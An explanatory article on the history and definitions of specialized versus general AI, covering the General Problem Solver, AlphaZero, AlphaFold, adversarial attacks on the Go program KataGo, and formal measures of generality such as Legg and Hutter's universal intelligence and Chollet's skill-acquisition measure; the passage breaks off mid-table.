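# Specialized and general artificial intelligence, and what generality would require

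## The two kinds of artificial intelligence and where the terms come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things for which people need intelligence. Specialized AI, also called narrow AI, is a system that can do only one task, or a small family of tasks, that its makers fixed in advance. A chess engine, for example, is a program that can beat every human player at chess but cannot play draughts. A human chess player can also cook dinner and learn an unfamiliar job. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be able to perform, or learn to perform, about the same variety of cognitive tasks as people can. Cognitive tasks involve taking in information, storing it, processing it and using it to make decisions.

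Specialized and general AI differ in generality, which is the range of tasks a system can handle. Generality is distinct from skill, so a game engine that wins may be able to do almost nothing else. Researchers have tried to measure generality formally, but they draw the line for general AI in different places. This is partly why some of them could argue in 2026 that general AI already existed while others denied it.

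### The general ambition of the 1950s

The founders of the field wanted the general kind. In August 1955 four researchers proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire studying what they called artificial intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve "problems now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. These are abilities that would help with many tasks, rather than single tasks like chess, and much of the later argument about general AI concerns them. The four also guessed that creative thinking might differ from competent but unimaginative thinking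 by including some randomness, guided by intuition. They thought the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but saw the main obstacle as "our inability to write programs" that used the machines fully. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems within the summer.

By 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a running program, the Logic Theorist, that found proofs for theorems in elementary logic. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), two of Newell's collaborators, point out in *In Pursuit of Mind*, their account of his research, that all of the program's methods and knowledge were specific to logic. Newell, Simon and Shaw then tried to write one program for many subjects, rather than a similar program for each, and called it the General Problem Solver.

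In *Allen Newell*, his memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) recalls that the two of them derived the program's central method in the summer of 1957 from the record of one subject who had talked aloud while solving logic problems. They named it means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal and identifies the most important difference. It then looks for an operator, an available action that reduces that kind of difference, and applies it. If the operator can't be applied yet, the program treats the obstacle as a smaller problem and works on it in the same way. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. The main difference is a distance of 2,000 miles, which a flight would remove, but the traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket. Getting to the airport and buying a ticket therefore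 become subproblems, each with its own differences and operators.

This procedure contains nothing specific to travel or logic. Newell later described the General Problem Solver as the first program with "pretensions to generality", because it separated its problem-solving machinery from the description of any particular problem. Simon announced that there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn and create". The textbook chapter *GPS* presents this remark alongside the program's "grandiose vision" of solving any problem, given a suitable description.

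The difficulty was producing a suitable description of each domain. Simon explains that somebody had to supply a way of representing situations, a set of operators, and information about which operators reduced which differences. In the travel example, somebody had to decide beforehand that location, money and tickets matter and that the colour of the suitcase does not. Laird and Rosenbloom regard that choice as a key part of solving any problem, and a programmer made it. The researchers found ways for the program to build operators from a few primitive ones and to learn which operator suited which difference, but a person still had to choose what to represent. The program also tended to create ever deeper subproblems, with no way to go back and check whether the original plan still made sense.

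The General Problem Solver's method was general, but the program became specialized each time a person prepared it for a subject. A fair test of a system's generality is still how much a person must do before the system can start on a new kind of problem.

### The turn to single tasks

Over the following decades most of the field gave up the general aim in practice. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) describes a major shift of emphasis from general-purpose programs to highly specialized ones, which he calls performance programs. Two of the best known came out of Newell's own work on the general mind. He had begun to write knowledge as large collections of separate if-then rules, and he lectured on the idea at Stanford in 1967. Two members of his audience used it in DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. A decade or so later, a colleague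 of Newell's used rules of the same kind in R1, which configured computer systems for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was among the first AI programs in daily commercial use. Both programs were valuable because people had built into them a great deal of knowledge about one subject, which was of no use in any other.

IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 2016 AlphaGo, from the Google company DeepMind, beat one of the best players of the board game Go. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists both as arguably already superhuman, though only in a narrow sense. It also lists AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

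Nilsson did not think the specialized work had been a mistake. He expected a revival of general, humanlike programs that would use the specialized ones as tools, much as people do. This was a good guess, since many current AI systems use a calculator program for arithmetic and a search engine to look up facts.

### How "artificial general intelligence" got its name

The phrase itself appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which Gubrud (1997) feared that new technologies, including "advanced artificial general intelligence", would set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy to control. He meant machines that roughly match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and do the work in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, flying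 an aircraft and planning a battle. He defined the term by practical ability because he was concerned with whether a state could replace people in its factories and army with machines.

Few readers noticed the term, and others later invented it independently. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recounts that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broad, human-level AI and could not settle on a title. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would offend people. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he used it for the book, which came out in the middle of the decade, and then more widely. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

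The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil already used the terms "strong AI" and "narrow AI" for roughly this contrast. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the pair, partly because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which would needlessly insult the people who had built Deep Blue. "Narrow" remained in use, but "general" mostly replaced "strong". Goertzel concedes that "general" is also imperfect, because no real system will ever be equally good at every kind of problem. The same is true of people, so most definitions take the human range as the standard rather than requiring competence at everything conceivable.

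Researchers still disagree about how the new name affected the field. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, sees it as an effort to return to the original goal while colleagues were training computers to master single tasks. In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, calls it "a pejorative" that arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims. Both accounts can be true, because a term defined by contrast tends to carry a judgment about what it is contrasted with. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* still defines the term this way.

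### The official view in 2016

By the mid-2010s the two terms had entered government documents. In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council set out the US government's priorities for AI research. The council classed speech recognition, image recognition, translation and AlphaGo as narrow AI, and said AlphaGo would need "a significant re-engineering effort" to work on a wider range of problems. General AI was a long-term goal. It would have the flexibility of human intelligence in "learning, language, perception, reasoning, creativity, and planning", carry knowledge from one domain to another, and learn from experience and from people. The council saw little progress towards it. There was no consensus on timing, but the council reported that most AI researchers believed general AI was "still decades away".

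That was a fair statement of official opinion in 2016, though the National Science and Technology Council cited no survey, and the estimate helped its case for long-term public funding of research that industry would neglect. The list of abilities has lasted better than the forecast. A slide from a 2017 talk, on the website of the HPC User Forum, a group for users of high-performance computers, shows how people then pictured the divide. Narrow AI, labelled "Today's AI", learns from thousands of labelled examples, and its knowledge does not transfer to other tasks. General AI, labelled "Future AI?", learns from few examples or from unstructured data, applies its knowledge in new domains and has the full range of human cognitive abilities.

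The AI systems now in widest use fit neither of the slide's columns. They learn mostly from unlabelled text, and a single system can translate, write software and answer medical questions without being re-engineered. Whether it also has the full range of human abilities is a separate question. When the slide was made, there was no reason to expect that some traits in a column would appear without the others.

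### Minds, superintelligence and consciousness

People often confuse the distinction between specialized and general AI with other distinctions. The most common confusion comes from the phrase "strong AI", which had a settled meaning in philosophy before Kurzweil used it. John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the thesis that a computer with the right program really has a mind and understands things. He used "weak AI" for the modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Goertzel states the strong thesis more loosely, as the claim that we should assume a system has a mind if it behaves as if it has one. Searle rejected the thesis with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following written rules for handling the symbols. Searle argued that the man's answers could satisfy a native speaker, yet he would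 still understand no Chinese. This argument is about understanding, not the range of tasks a machine can do. If a machine could do every task a person can, Searle could accept that it was general AI and still deny that it understood anything.

Superintelligence differs from general AI in degree. The word usually means an intellect far above the human level in practically every domain, whereas general AI needs only to match roughly the range and level of human abilities. Some writers don't distinguish the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University website, uses "superintelligence", "AGI" and "strong AI" interchangeably. One argument for equating them comes from Gubrud, who reasoned that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could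 be copied without twenty years of schooling. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about what would follow from general AI and needs its own evidence.

Finally, a system is conscious if it feels or experiences anything. Gubrud said that his general systems need not be conscious. Most later definitions do not require consciousness either, for the practical reason that researchers can score a machine's performance on tasks but have no agreed test for experience.

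### Some basic vocabulary

A task is a piece of work whose results can be judged good or bad, such as choosing a chess move or translating a sentence. Engineers once wrote the rules for doing a task by hand, as the makers of R1 did. Most current systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over many examples until the model's outputs are close to the desired ones. The training distribution is the kind of examples the model learned from. A case unlike those examples, such as snow at night for a driving system trained only on sunny streets, is out of distribution. When learning one task improves performance on another, researchers call this transfer.

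A neural network is a model made of many layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is a large language model whose further training teaches it to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

An agent is a model running in a loop where it observes, acts, sees the result and acts again. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible by giving it tools, a memory and a way to act. The harness makes it harder to judge what the model itself can do. One speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most recent progress has come from harnesses and other additions, and little from making models bigger. He sees the loops and code interpreters in a harness as a return of the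 older, hand-written kind of AI.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. A high score is good evidence of how well a system performs those tasks. How well the score predicts performance on other tasks depends on how much the test questions differ from the model's training data, and the companies that train the largest models seldom publish enough about that data for outsiders to check.

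## Specialized AI and skill within a bounded task

Specialized systems work on bounded tasks. A task is bounded when somebody has fixed four things in advance: the inputs the system may receive, the outputs it may give, the measure of success, and the range of cases it will meet. In chess, the input is a position, the output is a legal move, success is the result of the game, and the cases are the positions that arise in play. Running a restaurant is not a bounded task. The owner may face a burst pipe or a tax inspection, nobody has listed the permitted responses, and people disagree about what counts as running it well.

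Once the four parts are fixed, a computer can practise on an enormous number of examples and score every attempt automatically. This is how machines have become better than people at some tasks.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules, as they describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). For chess, the input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most mark where each kind of piece stood in the last eight positions, and a few record facts such as whether castling is still legal. The output is a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, with the illegal ones set to zero. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

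The program combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces move probabilities, **p**, and a value, *v*, that estimates the final score. Its adjustable numbers start at random, so its first estimates are worthless, but the search improves on them. During training, the search runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's value for that position to update the average value of every move that led there. The number of times the simulations chose each move then gives a new set of probabilities, **π**. These are usually better than the network's own because they account for what could happen next.

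AlphaZero plays both sides of a game like this. When the game ends, the rules determine the true score, *z*, and training adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² is large when the network's prediction of who would win was far off, and the logarithm term is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The remaining term keeps the adjustable numbers small, which makes the network less likely to fit accidents of particular games. The improved network then guides a better search, and the games from that search train a still better network.

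Self-play works only because the task is bounded. The rules are exact, so the program can calculate the result of any move and score each game without a real opponent or a judge. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized processors to generate games, and their chess program trained on 44 million of them in nine hours. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing and judging positions better.

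### AlphaFold

Most useful tasks, unlike games, have no set of rules that a computer can play through. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, made predicting the shape a bounded task. Their program, AlphaFold 2, takes the protein's sequence of amino acids, the sequences of related proteins and sometimes the known shapes of a few relatives, and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen. A prediction succeeds if it matches the positions measured in laboratories. The task covers proteins like those in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures.

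The related sequences help show which amino acids touch in the folded protein. When two touch, a change in one often survives only if the other changes to compensate, so positions that vary together across many species are probably close together. AlphaFold keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of amino acids, and it passes information between them through 48 blocks of the network. Many of the updates work on triangles of amino acids, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the possible distance from A to C, and all the estimates have to fit a single three-dimensional structure. The last stage treats each amino acid as a separate piece that can move and turn. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network shifts them step by step into a structure. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the whole network to refine it.

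AlphaFold depended on the roughly 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, because it could not generate its own examples as AlphaZero did. Jumper and colleagues added to this data by having a trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on them together with the laboratory structures.

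DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a 2020 contest that tests predictions against protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids. Its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from.

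### Changing the board

Changing one of the four parts can remove this skill. AlphaZero's final layers accept only one size of input, so even a small change in board size makes it fail, as Fujita (2024) explains in *AlphaViT*. People, by contrast, often learn Go on a small board and then move to the full one without starting again.

Engineers can partly fix this. KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses AlphaZero's general method, condenses a board of any size into a fixed number of values. Fujita trained single networks to play Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello on boards of different sizes, and they came close to AlphaZero's strength. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) describes transfer between a wider set of games. Some networks played well on a larger board with no further training. For other pairs of games, training on the old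 game made the network worse at the new one, and further training did not correct this.

A network can also accept a new position as input and still play it badly. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) introduces a game in which players try to get four in a row on a seven-by-seven grid with one square blocked. With perfect play, the first player can win wherever the block is. Tan and Motani trained an AlphaZero-style player with the block in the centre, then tested it with the block moved one square diagonally. All the methods they tested could win as first player with the block in the centre, but only AlphaZero failed to win after the block moved. The older search programs still won because they worked out their moves afresh from the rules. More search did not always fix AlphaZero's play, but training with at least two block positions helped it handle others. The network was small and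 the game simple, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chess, but the benefit of varied training suggests that the player had learned moves suited to one block position rather than how to play the game in general.

### Beating KataGo at its own game

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an opposing program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the numbers inside the network. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

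The attacker first found a way to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained the attacker again. It then learned to draw KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker captured. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

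The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The rules, board and scoring were the same as before, and only the kinds of positions had changed. KataGo had learned by playing itself, and its games had probably included too few of these rings for it to learn how to judge them, so the task it had mastered was narrower than the game of Go.

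KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. They trained attackers against each defended program.

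| Defence | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
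| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 steps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an attack win rate of 27% against the December 2023 version at 65,536 steps, down from 65% at 4,096. But no defence stopped every new attack, and the vision transformer's failure makes it unlikely that the flaw comes from KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. They found that defending against any one known attack took little compute, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully.

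### Proteins unlike those in the archive

AlphaFold has a similar weakness. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, on 200 proteins. They replaced amino acids with ones chosen to disrupt the structure as much as possible. With 40% of the chain replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. With 20% replaced, its average confidence score was 0.62, just above the level users commonly treat as high confidence.

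Feldman and colleagues compared these predictions with AlphaFold's predictions for the unaltered proteins. They did not measure the altered proteins in a laboratory, so most of their results show that AlphaFold is insensitive to damage but do not establish that it is wrong. Their stronger evidence comes from 15 proteins known to switch between two folds. When they altered the parts that earlier experiments had linked to the switch, AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original shape.

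*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed more than 280,000 predictions and found that AlphaFold was poor at predicting such switches. Some of its successes came from memorized training structures. But memorization is not the whole explanation. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained without any proteins' alternative shapes. The retrained version predicted 57% of those shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but it consistently failed on fold-switching proteins.

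Jumper and colleagues said that AlphaFold learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. That is usually what a biologist wants to know about a natural protein, but it may not be for a deliberately damaged one, because laboratories rarely deposit such proteins in the archive.

### Learning a second task and losing the first

Training a specialized system on a new task can destroy its skill at the old one. Suppose engineers train a network to play chess well and then train it only on shogi. Both skills depend on the same adjustable numbers. Training on shogi changes those numbers to improve shogi play, and without chess examples to correct the changes, the network gets worse at chess. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, lists it among the open problems that general AI would have to solve, because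 systems that learn tasks one after another typically forget the earlier ones and the known remedies work only partly.

A network can forget even when it has room for both skills. Fujita's networks learned three games together and did about as well as networks trained on one game, or sometimes better. KataGo also kept its defences against earlier attackers through the nine rounds of training, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to its training data still including games from every previous round. Mixing in old examples is one way to prevent forgetting, but it requires keeping the examples and training on them again, so researchers are also looking for methods that let a model keep learning without them.

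### Three definitions of narrowness

A system is usually defined as narrow if it works in only one domain, or subject area. This definition is easy to apply to a chess engine but hard to apply to a large language model, because somebody must decide how large a domain can be. If language is a single domain, then law, medicine and programming all fall largely within it, and Kriuk objects that the word "domain" then means almost nothing. A calculator raises a different problem, since it does only arithmetic but is useful in nearly every subject. It is still narrow, because a person has to turn each problem into arithmetic first.

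Under another definition, a system is narrow if its makers trained it towards a single goal. This definition is precise, as the objective is usually written down as a formula, like AlphaZero's. But a language model's original objective, predicting text, is also a single goal, just as winning at chess is, and it produces many skills. Text includes translations, proofs, recipes and computer programs, and predicting each of them well requires different knowledge. The number of objectives is therefore a poor measure of generality unless one also knows how varied the examples are. The definition also doesn't apply to a calculator, which has no training objective.

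Kriuk defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a human has to alter it from outside whenever the setting demands new behaviour. This definition captures the lesson of the General Problem Solver, which needed a person to prepare it for each new subject. Kriuk concludes that today's language models are mostly narrow despite their wide abilities, because people keep adapting them through new instructions, further training and changes to the information they can look up.

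He also offers a rough measure, the adaptivity index:

α = (1 − *h*/*h*ₘₐₓ) × ρ

Here *h* is the average number of settings a person must choose for each new task, *h*ₘₐₓ is the number for a specialist system tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If a system needs 5 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 95% as well, it scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that designers could game it by moving human choices into the original training. His book presents an argument and reports no new experiments.

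The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as altering a system. Kriuk treats an instruction to a language model as human intervention. But an employee also needs instructions when the job changes, and nobody would call her narrow for that reason. If instructions are treated as ordinary inputs instead, language models become much less narrow under the definition. The definition also fails to count as narrow some systems that people would ordinarily call narrow. Kriuk's own example is a program that adapts without help, choosing all its own settings, but can only solve one class of equations.

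Any definition must also specify whether it describes a learning algorithm or the trained player it produces, as AlphaZero shows. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong". This is true of the algorithm, which used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate player for each game, and the chess player cannot play Go. People also had to supply the rules and decide how to represent the board and the moves. The algorithm itself is general only among problems with exact rules and a clear final score.

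The definition by domain works best if one replaces the vague word "domain" with a list of the tasks a system can do. Kriuk's question is also useful, because two systems with the same list may need very different amounts of human work before they can do something new.

### Why specialized systems remain in use

One reason people still build systems for a single task, even though one language model can do many, is that a specialized system can use much less computation. A calculator multiplies two numbers with a tiny fraction of the computation a language model needs. Kriuk argues that when a task is narrow and stable, a specialist will do more per unit of computing than any general system. He gives no measurements, but the argument is plausible for work that a company repeats millions of times. There is also a theoretical case that no learning method can be best at every problem.

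Specialized systems are also easier to test. If the inputs and outputs are fixed, engineers can collect a representative sample of cases, measure the error rate and expect about the same rate in use. Kriuk notes that regulation in medicine, finance and transport depends on such limits. A component with a fixed job is easier to replace as well, because engineers can check the new version against the same cases without redesigning everything around it. A representative sample is much harder to define for a system that accepts any request.

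These tests are reliable only while the cases stay the same. For an email spam filter, the wording of messages may change, spam may become more common, or users may change their minds about which messages are unwanted. Spammers also study the filter and write messages to get past it. Somebody has to notice each change and retrain the filter, and that labour is part of the filter's cost. Ordinary use may not reveal a weakness either. Go players, including many professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring trick before their program found it.

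## Generality as range, performance and speed of learning

People who call a system general may mean that it can do many tasks, that it does them well, or that it learns new ones quickly. A list of tasks describes only the system's range, so it does not settle which of two systems is more general. For example, one system might do three tasks very well, another might do thirty badly, and a third might do none until it has had an afternoon to learn. The two best-known formal measures weigh range, performance and speed of learning differently.

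### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, later worked on a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced well-known definitions of human intelligence to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the idea into a formula.

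The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. An agent that always guesses one will be right half the time. A chess match or a day's work in an office would fit the same pattern. The agent's score in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect, and Legg and Hutter allow only environments where this total cannot exceed 1.

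There are infinitely many possible environments, so a formula cannot give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. An environment's complexity, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

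Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist gets a perfect score in the first and zero in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
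| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist wins narrowly. But if the specialist's score in B rises from 0 to 0.2, its total becomes 0.55 and it wins, although it is still bad at two of the three tasks. Because the formula combines range and performance into one number, enough skill in a heavily weighted environment can make up for a lack of range.

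Real specialists would usually score much lower than this one, because their tasks are more complex. If the specialist had been perfect only in C, its total would have been 0.125. Describing chess takes a long program, so chess has a tiny weight, and Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low. They rank it below a basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because that learner can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

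Legg and Hutter favour simple environments to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because it comes from the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the definition's wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One reason for doubt is that short programs can rarely describe the tasks people care about. A program that described a restaurant, with its customers, suppliers and plumbing, would be enormous, so running a restaurant successfully would add almost nothing to an agent's total score.

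The measure also has two technical problems. First, no program can calculate *K* for every environment, because even after finding a short description one generally cannot rule out a shorter one. Second, *K* depends on the computer or programming language used to write the descriptions, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the machine alters each *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reorder the agents. If C took one bit to describe on another machine and A took three, the specialist in the table would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, while the generalist would stay at 0.525. Legg and Hutter accept that rankings can change, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple reference machines.

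Legg and Hutter therefore offer universal intelligence as a definition and leave a practical test for later. Such a test could generate random programs, treat each as an environment, and weight an agent's scores by the programs' lengths. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called it "not straightforward". Nobody knows how a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses.

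### Skill and what it cost to acquire

An agent's universal intelligence depends on the rewards it collects, not on how it acquired its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that how it acquired the skill matters most. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task or by giving it enough practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

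Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with the right action. In a new situation, it copies the action for the nearest stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it would have very little ability to generalize, and more data would not increase that ability.

He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task in some chosen range, the system earns roughly

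skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over the tasks, weighted by how much each one matters. Chollet measures the last three quantities with lengths of programs, much as Legg and Hutter measure complexity. He starts from the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program's information that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information in each training step, as a fraction of the same program, added up over all the steps. If a slow learner fails to absorb something and has to see it again, the information counts again. Generalization difficulty is the fraction still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. It is zero if that program already copes with the test.

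Two systems could learn to file a company's invoices equally well, both reaching a skill of 1, with a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.1. If one learns from three examples, with a total experience of 0.3, it scores 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25, on Chollet's measure. If the other needs 100,000 invoices, with a total experience of 20, it scores 0.5 ÷ 20.1, or about 0.025. The first system's score is about 50 times higher, though both would get the same mark on a filing test. The gap could be larger still, because 100,000 invoices may include nearly every kind in the test, which would push the second system's generalization difficulty towards zero.

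Chollet is also less confident in Occam's razor. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule might be that positive numbers are true. If the next number is −0.1, labeled "true", that rule fails, while a longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. The example shows that the simplest account of past cases can discard information needed for a later one. It doesn't refute Occam's razor, since the short rule would have been correct if −0.1 had been labeled "false".

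Chollet's quantities are no easier to calculate than *K*, because they also refer to shortest programs. His practical substitute is ARC, a set of puzzles that each give a few worked examples of an unstated rule. ARC has encouraged work on learning from very little data. For example, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, by Liao and Gu, describes a program built to solve the puzzles with no earlier training. Somebody must also choose the range of tasks and decide how much each one matters. Chollet accepts this and thinks a single absolute scale of intelligence is a mistake. He proposes human tasks as the range because they are the only ones researchers can assess meaningfully at present.

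*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, since a hospital choosing a system to read X-rays today will care how accurate the system is, not how quickly it learned. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how a system will perform when the work changes, which is when a lack of generality causes problems.

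### No Free Lunch

Both measures require a choice about which problems count. No measure can avoid this choice, because the No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, implies that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method can therefore beat random guessing only if it suits the problems it will meet.

A small example is enough to prove the point for learning. There are eight functions that assign "yes" or "no" to each of three inputs. A learner sees a function's values for the first two inputs and must guess the third. The table gives the results for a learner that always repeats the second value and one that always reverses it.

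| First value | Second value | Third value | Repeating | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
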